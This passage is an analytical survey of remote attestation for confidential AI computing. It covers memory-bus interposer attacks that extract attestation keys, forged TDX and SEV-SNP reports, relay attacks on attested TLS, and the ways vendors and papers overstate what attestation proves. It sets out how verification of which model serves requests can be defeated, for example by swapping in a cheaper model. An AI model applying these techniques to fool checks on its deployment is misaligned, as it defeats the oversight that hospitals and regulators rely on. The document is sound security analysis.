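Encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key *K* always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a diagnostic program writes either "tumour" or "no tumour" to one address for each scan. Someone recording the memory traffic sees only two ciphertexts, and if they know one patient's diagnosis, they can work out everyone else's without breaking the encryption. WireTap and TEE.fail apply this idea to the numbers that signing software fetches from memory while it uses a private key. The attacks work even if the software is written so that its timing reveals nothing about the key, which is a common precaution.

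The first SGX processors, made for PCs, varied the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server versions dropped this to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The change made TEEs practical for large AI models, which need that capacity, but it also exposed the attestation keys.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from the Intel enclave that certifies the Quoting Enclave's key. They used it to certify their own signing keys, which could then sign any SGX or TDX report. The machines had the attestation status "UpToDate", which meant that no security fix was missing. Verifiers could respond to Foreshadow by requiring newer firmware, but they can't do that here because Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change how the processor encrypts memory.

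A dishonest diagnostic company could therefore give the hospital a quote with the tested model's hash while running a cheaper model on an ordinary server that exposed the scans. Intel can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key has leaked, but it is unlikely to hear about a key that the machine's owner extracted and kept secret. When researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

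The result on AMD's newest servers was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's latest defence against such leaks turned on. They did not obtain AMD's attestation key, which belongs to a separate processor on the chip, so the attack breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality but does not by itself let anyone sign a report about arbitrary software.

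Stealing one application's key can still do wide damage. Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, stored the same master key in the enclave of every machine that ran it. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's own key, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

### A borrowed GPU report

NVIDIA's signing keys stayed secret, but the researchers ran a language-model application without a TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own.

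The method works because the hospital relies on Intel's signature to link the GPU's report *R* to the virtual machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign

quote = Sign(*sk*_stolen, (approved measurements, H(*n* || *R*)))

with a genuine *R* from a GPU in another building. NVIDIA's signature still shows that some GPU was in confidential mode, but no longer that this GPU processed the hospital's scans. PAL\*M's security proof does not cover this attack.

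### Genuine signatures on false measurements

An attacker does not need to steal a key if they can make the real signer report the wrong measurement. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a $159 interposer that drops selected memory writes. The processor later reads the old data and accepts it, because the encryption cannot show that data is current.

The researchers started a TDX virtual machine containing software of their choice. They interfered with the tables that control its memory to replace its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX Module then issued a valid report with the false value. The forgery also works in TDX's stronger mode, which checks memory for tampering. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory without changing its attestation.

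Other researchers obtained false reports from AMD processors using only software. *Fabricked* (2026) exploits the machine's untrusted start-up firmware, which helps configure the links between parts of the processor. The attack sends some writes to the wrong place during start-up, so that a table protecting confidential virtual machines is set up incorrectly. The attacker can then forge reports or run a victim's virtual machine in debug mode. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeds every time.

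AMD treated this as a flaw to fix. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists corrected firmware, some of it released in late 2025, before the researchers published in April 2026. It also gives the minimum version numbers that a verifier should look for in a report. AMD also acknowledged a related software attack, which Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) disclosed in May in *BreakFAST*. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another way to misroute data and forge valid reports. A verifier should still require current firmware, but these repeated discoveries make it risky to assume that it has no such flaw.

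### What "out of scope" leaves to the customer

AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP does not aim to stop them. Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

This limit is reasonable if the customer trusts the people who run the data centre and fears only a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications adopted them to avoid trusting the operator. Some networks admitted any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of where it was located.

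The hospital's risk depends on who owns the server. If the diagnostic company rents it from a large cloud provider, the company would need help from someone with access to the provider's racks to attack it. If the company runs its own data centre, the chip makers' assumption fails, because the company itself controls the building. The TPM had the same limitation.

Even a well-run data centre faces some risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues estimate that someone can install their interposer in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack in software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get access.

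Attestation still makes it harder for a company to cheat on its own servers. To switch models, the company has to open a server and do skilled work that employees might report, instead of just editing a configuration file. That may deter a company that wants to save a little money on computing, but probably not one with a lot to gain.

### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

A relay attack can work only if the attestation evidence is not securely tied to the connection. Many attested versions of TLS replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which identifies the software but not the server.

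*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that someone controlling the network can divert a client's connection from the intended server to any other server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. If an attacker compromises one such server, clients trying to reach any of the others are at risk. A client can prevent this by also checking a certificate for the server's identity.

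*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay attack that works even when a protocol has been fixed against diversion. It covers protocols that send evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys, and analyses seven ways to tie the evidence to that handshake. Four use a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a secret-derivation value from early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three use different combinations of the last three values. ProVerif, an automated protocol checker, found that all seven allowed relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented this result as part of the work on diversion, but the paper treats the two attacks as independent.

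In Knauth and colleagues' 2018 design, the TEE puts the server's public key, *pk*, in its quote and signs the handshake with the matching private key, *sk*. Separately, the client and the server agree on a session secret. Each picks a private number, raises a public base to that power, divides the result by a prime and sends the remainder. In a toy version with base 5 and prime 23, a client whose private number is 6 sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8.

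| Who answers the client | Number picked | Value sent | Session secret | Contents of the quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine TEE | 15 | 19 | 19^6 mod 23 = 2 | Nonce and *pk* |
| An attacker who has stolen *sk* | 3 | 10 | 10^6 mod 23 = 6 | Nonce and *pk* |

The attacker obtains a fresh quote from the genuine TEE and signs the handshake with the stolen private key *sk*. The client accepts, but it now shares its session secret with the attacker. It cannot detect this from the quote, which does not depend on the session secret.

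The attack therefore requires a stolen key, though a less valuable one than in TEE.fail, because it belongs to one server's TLS software and cannot sign new quotes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public record of this flaw in the confidential AI system Cocos, an attacker could extract the key through physical access, an attack like Foreshadow or another side channel. The record rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. According to its description, every version from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 is vulnerable and no patch was available at publication, but its list of version ranges gives 0.8.2 as the fixed version, so running 0.8.2 does not by itself show that a system is patched.

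Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead. Both ends can derive a value *e* from the finished connection's secrets, and the TEE then requests a quote with

report data = H(*n* || *e*)

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, each with a different value of *e*. The TEE would attest the value from its own connection, and the client would see that it did not match the client's value. This check would not stop an attacker who had stolen the attestation key, since that attacker could sign a quote containing the client's *e*.

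Developers have begun to make the change. The industry consortium for confidential computing archived its vulnerable implementation in July 2026, and the company Privasys moved attestation to after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable in their September draft. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) identified the affected versions of Contrast.

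### How much harm a diverted connection does

Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its severity score of 7.5 exceeds Fabricked's 5.9. The comparison is weaker for omitting WireTap and TEE.fail, which let an attacker forge evidence outright but have no score because the vendors placed them out of scope.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not remote attestation itself. The proposed repair is consistent with this argument because it doesn't change the hardware.

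Sakurai goes further in *TEE Anchor* (2026), arguing that a client should trust two machines equally if both pass the same attestation, so diversion from one to the other does no harm unless the attacker can physically reach the second. On this view, a relay also requires a physical attack, because only that would release the key from a properly designed TEE. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers some support by grouping diversion and relay under one outcome, in which the client sends a secret to an accepted receiver whose data the adversary can read. Diversion to an uncompromised machine would not produce that outcome.

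Sakurai reaches his conclusion by excluding software bugs and unknown flaws in the TEE. Foreshadow, Fabricked and Mior all gave attackers access without touching the hardware, and a verifier cannot rule out that someone has already found the next such flaw. His argument is also more about confidentiality than about which model answers. Two servers can have the same launch measurement but different weights if the weights are not part of the measured software. A company could then divert the hospital from the server with the tested model to one with a cheaper model, without compromising either server. The hospital therefore has to check H(*W*) for the connection it is using.

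### Vouching for where a machine stands

If the memory encryption in existing processors can't be repaired, a verifier can at least check whether a machine is somewhere an attacker is unlikely to reach. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a November 2024 talk that made this argument and a later working group that included people at Google. The group's work faded before anyone built the cheap interposers. Since then, several organisations have proposed ways to add information about a machine's owner or location to attestation evidence.

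Sakurai's TEE Anchor works as follows:

1. An organisation takes the unique chip identifier from each of its machines' attestation evidence or certificates.
2. It signs a certificate for each identifier and publishes the certificates.
3. A verifier checks the machine's attestation in the usual way.
4. The verifier then compares the chip identifier in that evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.

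Evidence relayed from a machine elsewhere fails the last step because it contains a different identifier. A quote forged with a key extracted from an attacker's own machine also fails, because Intel's certificate ties that key to that machine's chip. The check added about 5 milliseconds on TDX. TEE Anchor also supports Arm's forthcoming TEE, though Sakurai could test that only in emulation.

The alternatives differ in who signs and what the verifier compares. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces the chip's own signing key with one that AMD derives for a particular cloud provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) let owners sign their machines' identifiers. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to the TPM. The TEE's report identifies a key in the host's TPM, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM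 is one of its own.

| Method | Who vouches | Supported TEEs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Other organisations probably cannot use it |
| POE | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | The owner may be the party under suspicion |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm | The verifier must trust that organisation's physical security |
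| DCEA | The cloud provider | Confidential virtual machines linked to a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote |

The drawbacks of the rival methods come partly from a comparison by Sakurai, who designed one of the four. His objection to the TPM is sound, however. Researchers have extracted TPM signing keys by timing the chip's operations, without physical access, so DCEA's use of one gives an attacker another component to target. But DCEA also ties the machine to infrastructure that the provider has certified separately, instead of relying only on the processor's identifier.

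Who signs the endorsement matters more to the hospital than these technical differences. If the diagnostic company owns the servers and signs an endorsement for them, it is vouching for itself. An endorsement from a large cloud provider helps if the hospital trusts that provider to keep the company away from the hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is more independent because several organisations keep a joint registry of chips and their locations. Its members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly, but it provides a check by someone other than the owner.

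None of these methods monitors the server room, so an insider could install DDRop's interposer in a listed machine and the machine's chip identifier would still match. A thief could also extract a machine's key during delivery, before the new owner registers the machine. Sakurai suggests dealing with this by resetting the machine's attestation identity on arrival.

The verifier also needs a reliable way to learn which identifiers are legitimate, a question that Sardar and colleagues say came up in standards discussions. Parno described the same problem in 2008, when Alice could not tell which TPM was in her computer. Designers built direct anonymous attestation to stop verifiers from recognising individual chips, which a hospital worried about physical attacks needs to do.

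### If the signature algorithm fails

Everything in this chain, from the quote to the certificate that vouches for a machine's location, uses public-key signatures. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon sign their current evidence with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer's public key is

*Q* = *dG*

where *d* is the private key and *G* is a fixed point on the curve that everyone knows. The scheme is secure only if nobody can feasibly work out *d* from *Q*.

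The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may or may not affect ECDSA. Their joint statement names no algorithms, so it leaves open whether the weaknesses concern signatures at all and whether anyone can forge a quote. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, which is some reassurance to a hospital using attestation today, but not evidence about the particular signatures the hospital relies on.

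A practical attack on ECDSA would do more damage than TEE.fail. An attacker could compute a private key from a published certificate without physical access to a server. If the certificate belonged to a manufacturer's root, the attacker could certify nonexistent chips with any identifier. Certificates of ownership or location signed with ECDSA could also be forged. Apple's two independent roots of trust would not help if both vendors used ECDSA.

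Old evidence would also lose value. A hospital might rely for years on a signed record of how a model was trained or tested, but after such a break it could not tell a genuine record from a later forgery. A transparency log could help if independent witnesses had copied the record's hash before the break, because their copies would show that the record already existed.

New signature schemes will be easier to introduce on some machines than others. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD's firmware derives the attestation key from secrets inside the chip, so a firmware update might be able to derive a post-quantum key instead. But the chip must first verify the update with the signature scheme AMD built into it.

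## What was measured and what was claimed, compared across the generations

Even if nobody has forged or diverted the evidence, the hospital can still read too much into it. *AMD SEV-SNP*, written at the company Confidential.ai, has two lists that help prevent this. The lists cover one family of hardware, but most entries apply to the others too.

| A valid report proves that | It does not prove that |
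|---|---|
| Genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP produced it | The code in the virtual machine is correct or secure |
| The hardware has a particular firmware and microcode version | Nobody has compromised the virtual machine since launch |
| The virtual machine started from particular measured bytes | The hypervisor behaves properly outside the protected area |
| The virtual machine supplied particular report data | No side channel is leaking information |
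| A particular party authorised the launch, if the owner used that option | Closed code does what its vendor says |

Even the left-hand column has exceptions. The same primer describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed from which AMD's first SEV-SNP chips derive their signing keys. With that seed, an attacker could forge reports for any firmware version. A patch has since fixed the flaw that gave the researchers their way in.

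### The generations side by side

The last column below assumes that the signing keys are still secret, unlike those in TEE.fail, and that the verifier has made all the usual checks.

| Generation | What was measured | When | Who signed | What readers were invited to conclude | Strongest sentence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM boot, from 1999 | Firmware, bootloader, kernel | As the machine starts | The TPM | This is a trusted system | A genuine TPM signed register values that match this boot log. |
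| IMA, 2004 | Programs, libraries, kernel modules | As each one loads | The TPM | The server runs only good software | Since the last boot, the measured kernel has recorded loading files with these hashes. |
| Property-based attestation, 2004 | The configuration, hidden from the verifier | As the machine starts | The TPM and a certifier | The machine has the property | A certifier vouches that the reported configuration has this property. |
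| Enclaves and confidential virtual machines, from 2013 | Initial memory | At launch | Intel, AMD or Amazon | The cloud company cannot reach the data | The signer's platform launched this initial software, which submitted this report data. |
| Confidential GPUs, from the H100 | GPU firmware and configuration | When the GPU starts | NVIDIA's chip | The answer came from a protected GPU | A genuine GPU in confidential mode reported this firmware. |
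| Attested training, from 2024 | Data, settings, resulting weights | During the run | A cloud company's virtual TPM, or Intel | The model has no forbidden data or backdoors | A known program reported that it trained on these files and produced weights with this hash. |
| Attested audits, from 2024 | Weights, test, score | During the test | Intel or Amazon | The model meets the requirement | A known program reported that it ran this test on these weights and got this score. |
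| Signed receipts, 2026 | Weights, request, answer | Weights at loading, the rest at each request | The serving program, with a key that the TEE's quote covers | The tested model gave this answer | A known program reported that it had loaded weights with this hash and gave this answer to this request. |
| EVOLVE, 2026 | Input, output, four status flags | During each operation | Intel | The requested model computed this answer undisturbed | A known monitor reported that the requested operation finished without a forbidden write or indirect call. |
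| Proof-of-guardrail, 2026 | Filter program, question, answer | Program at launch, the rest at each answer | Amazon | The agent is safe, a reading its researchers warn against | A known filter program handled this question and answer. |

From attested training onwards, every statement in the last column depends on what a program did or reported, so it also depends on someone having read that program's code.

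### Five ways in which claims widen

- *From identity to behaviour.* People turn a hash that identifies software into a claim about how the software acts, as when AICert's promoters wrote that its certificates could rule out backdoors.
- *From launch to run time.* A customer may take a signed receipt as evidence of the server's present state, although the quote behind it dates from start-up.
- *From one machine to a whole service.* Venice's customers see evidence from the gateway only, but the privacy promise also covers the GPU servers behind it.
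- *From a test that ran to a test that means something.* Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future AI laws might endorse attested benchmarks, but their evidence cannot show that a benchmark measures what a law requires.
- *From "this was done" to "nothing else was done".* PAL\*M can document a declared training run, but it cannot show that the developer made no secret ones.

### Claims in sales material

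Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, says in its question-and-answer page *AI Attestation* that attestation can prove which model serves a customer's requests, because the workload measurement includes the model's program, weights and configuration.

The supplier has to meet that condition, because a typical launch measurement leaves out the weights, and Fortanix's own list of what a GPU reports omits them too. Even if the supplier adds them to the measurement, the customer has to rely on the program to use them for each answer.

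Fortanix also calls forgery unrealistic, arguing that nobody can extract a signing key from the silicon without destroying the chip. TEE.fail and the attack on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips both extracted keys from working machines. Fortanix adds that a nonce defeats an attacker who presents another device's report. A nonce does prevent the reuse of old reports, but it doesn't stop a cuckoo attack, where the attacker relays the nonce to the other device. Fortanix is more careful about reference values, and warns that checking evidence against incorrect ones creates false assurance.

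Some research papers also claim more than was measured. *Beyond Training* defines attested inference as letting a third party confirm that a specific model produced a given output, and describes a TEE as attesting the integrity of its own computation. No current TEE attests its computation without extra software such as EVOLVE's monitor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* is more exact. It concludes that if all the checks pass, the relying party has evidence that the system was launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. It adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE, the hardware vendor and an up-to-date list of expected values.

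The certificate company DigiCert claims in *Secure AI models* that hashing and signing a model gives "proof that the model is exactly what it claims to be". This assumes that the signer described the model truthfully, which a signature cannot show.

*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of slides by Trzupek from the same company, applies attestation to an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. One slide, headed "From faith to evidence", lists five parties and what each must take on trust. The regulator wants only the cleared model to run. Here the hospital operates the scanner, so it is the party under suspicion. The slide's solution is "Model hash in the attestation equals the cleared-version hash."

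This comparison requires someone to record the cleared model's hash in a form that verifiers can use. Trzupek acknowledges in a later slide that no standard formats yet exist for the reference values of model weights. He also says that many hospital scanners have at most a TPM. For a scanner without a TPM, his method gives "proof only of 'file state'", which does not show what the scanner ran.

The slides include the log of a real deployment on TDX. The only measurement listed in it is the first run-time register, which normally covers firmware settings. Later lines show that the key service released the model's key and the enclave decrypted the model. This is good evidence that the key exchange worked, but the lines on the slide don't show the model's hash being compared with that of an approved model.

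### Attestation as compliance

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, cites a study in which 77% of organisations named DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, as a reason for adopting confidential computing. The survey found that neither researchers nor regulators had specified a standard set of evidence for showing compliance. It also states that Articles 9 and 17 of the EU's AI Act explicitly require protection for data in use. Those articles are about risk management and quality management, so a company would have to argue that they imply such protection.

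MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), a draft annex to a framework for attesting running systems, matches attestation evidence to individual security controls in several standards. Software could then issue a signed statement that a machine satisfies a control, and the statement would expire when the machine's attested state changed. For most of the standards, MITRE marks every control it lists as having "Full" coverage, which means the evidence completely satisfies the control's technical requirements.

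The draft repeatedly warns that these statements do not replace audits or certify compliance. One of its examples is CMMC Level 2, a certification for US defence contractors with 110 controls. MITRE found relevant attestation evidence for about 21 of them, or 19%. But the draft also includes plans for combined statements such as "CMMC Level 2 – all mapped technical controls PASS". A buyer who overlooks the word "mapped" would read this as a claim about all 110 controls.

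Evidence can also match a control only loosely. For the audit requirement in the US health privacy law HIPAA, MITRE lists a public log and a history of attestation results as evidence. Neither would show which employee opened a patient's scan, so a hospital would still need an ordinary access log.

For German hospitals, "attestation" can mean two different things. According to the accounting and law firm Rödl (2025), the health sector has needed a "C5 Type 2 attestation" for cloud services since July 2025. This is an auditor's report that the provider's controls worked over a period of time, and no chip signs it. The 2026 edition of the C5 criteria also covers remote attestation. KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says that the new edition grades remote attestation from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where the customer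 verifies a fully trusted environment. The new edition applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue C5:2026*. A hospital that hears "the cloud is C5-attested" therefore needs to ask which kind of attestation the speaker means and who checked it.

In US procurement, "attestation" has also meant a signed form in which a software producer declares that it follows secure development practices. Federal agencies used to collect these forms, but the White House budget office withdrew the requirement in 2026. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) quotes the office's director's complaint that the rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The complaint was about self-declarations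 rather than hardware evidence, but it could also apply to signed compliance statements from machines if buyers only collect them.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, takes a stricter view. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology is not enough to secure a whole system and does not meet the requirements on exposure to non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud providers. ANSSI says users can never meaningfully attest a shared "confidential service" that the provider controls, and should treat it with the same caution as the ordinary version.

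### Web Environment Integrity

Google tried something similar with personal devices. In May 2023, *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) proposed adding a feature called Web Environment Integrity to the Chrome browser. A website could request a signed token from the device's platform, at first Android, attesting to the software the visitor was using, and then decide how far to trust that visitor.

Wiser had reasonable aims. Bots bought concert tickets ahead of real customers and made spam look popular. To catch them, websites collected many details about each visitor's browser, which also let the sites track people. Wiser hoped a token would replace this fingerprinting and reveal less about each visitor.

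The proposal treated the state of a device's software as evidence of its user's intentions. Wiser wrote that websites use fingerprinting to check that "a real human is using a real device". 9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* quotes the proposal's explanatory document, which also mentioned transparency about whether a human was present. But a bot can operate a device that passes attestation. Rick Byers, a Chromium developer, pointed out in the same discussion that he could connect an attested device to a screen, keyboard and mouse controlled by AI. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, added that fraudsters could cheaply hire people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks.

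Most critics were more worried about exclusion. EFF's *WEI?* warned that some websites would probably block anyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to compete. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) cautioned that requiring attestation from users' devices could make the internet less open. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* lists Mozilla and the browser company Brave among the other critics.

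Wiser shared the concern about exclusion and suggested a "holdback", in which Chrome would withhold the token from a random share of eligible visitors. Suppose 900 of a site's 1,000 visitors are honest people whose devices can attest, 50 are honest people with modified phones or other browsers, and 50 are bots that cannot attest.

| Tokens withheld from eligible visitors | Visitors without a token | Honest people turned away if the site requires a token | Bots as a share of visitors without a token |
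|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 190 | 140 | 26% |

With the holdback, a site that requires tokens loses almost three times as many honest visitors, so it has more reason to let everyone in. But the site can then infer less about a visitor from a missing token. Anti-fraud companies told Google that holdbacks would make the system less useful to them. Byers suggested starting with a large holdback and reducing it if the benefits appeared without the harms.

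Google dropped the proposal in November 2023, archived its documents and removed the code from Chromium, but continued with a narrower experiment for media embedded in Android apps. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) notes that Apple had already shipped a related scheme, Private Access Tokens, and that Google offered two attestation services that were more limited. Public opposition ended the plan, so its withdrawal does not show that attestation was useless against fraud. A token that some bots can obtain may still make fraud more expensive, but it is not evidence that a visitor is human or honest.

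### When a wider claim is earned

Some claims about attestation have broadened because new measurements support them. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that repeatedly checks the kernel's internal tables and watches programs, files and network connections. Joshua Guttman, a co-author, had asked for evidence about the running system in his 2008 report. If an intruder alters the kernel after launch, a later check can catch it, so a provider can say more about run time than a launch measurement allows.

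The provider still cannot say that nothing has gone wrong, because an intruder might change something the checks do not cover, or undo a change before the next check. To protect privacy and save bandwidth, a component in or next to the TEE evaluates the raw evidence and publishes only the result, so customers have to trust that component. The framework is a draft for public comment, and MITRE's page announcing it, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, describes run-time attestation as "largely undefined".

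Public logs can support wider claims too. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. A log cannot replace that audit, but it stops an operator from hiding a build from auditors. In Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web*, a participating website commits to its code in a public log, and the browser rejects any code that is not in the log. The user's browser therefore checks the website, which is the reverse of Google's proposal.

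A named certifier can also take responsibility for what no chip can measure. Edgeless Systems' *Case study* says the company's software meets a rule set by gematik, a German public body, that operators must have no access to patient records, but this assumes the operator will not attack its own hardware. In Berg's 2024 slides on a planned German health cloud, gematik provides the attestation service, so hospitals would rely on gematik instead of the operator to decide which systems are acceptable.

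Even without these additions, a narrow guarantee can deter fraud by making it harder to switch models unnoticed. Despite its doubts, ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence.

A wider claim counts as earned growth if the evidence would look different when the claim was false, and the relying party or someone it trusts could notice. If the evidence would look the same, the claim is scope creep until somebody adds a measurement, a log or a certifier's judgement that would expose a false claim.

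Apple claims that a user's device sends Private Cloud Compute requests only to publicly listed software. Attestation supports this claim as long as the hardware's keys are safe, since the device would send nothing to a server running an unlisted build. Attestation would not support the stronger claim that the listed software never leaks data, because a listed build with an undiscovered leak would produce the same evidence as one without.

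The regulator in Trzupek's slides wants to know that only the cleared model runs on the MRI scanner. The scanner's attested hash doesn't establish this, because it would still match the cleared version if the hospital also sent scans to an uncleared model on another computer. A match supports the narrower claim that the cleared model is on the scanner. To support the stronger claim, the manufacturer could have the scanner's measured software refuse any other weights and sign every diagnosis. If doctors accepted only signed diagnoses, they would reject a result from the other computer because it would have no valid signature.
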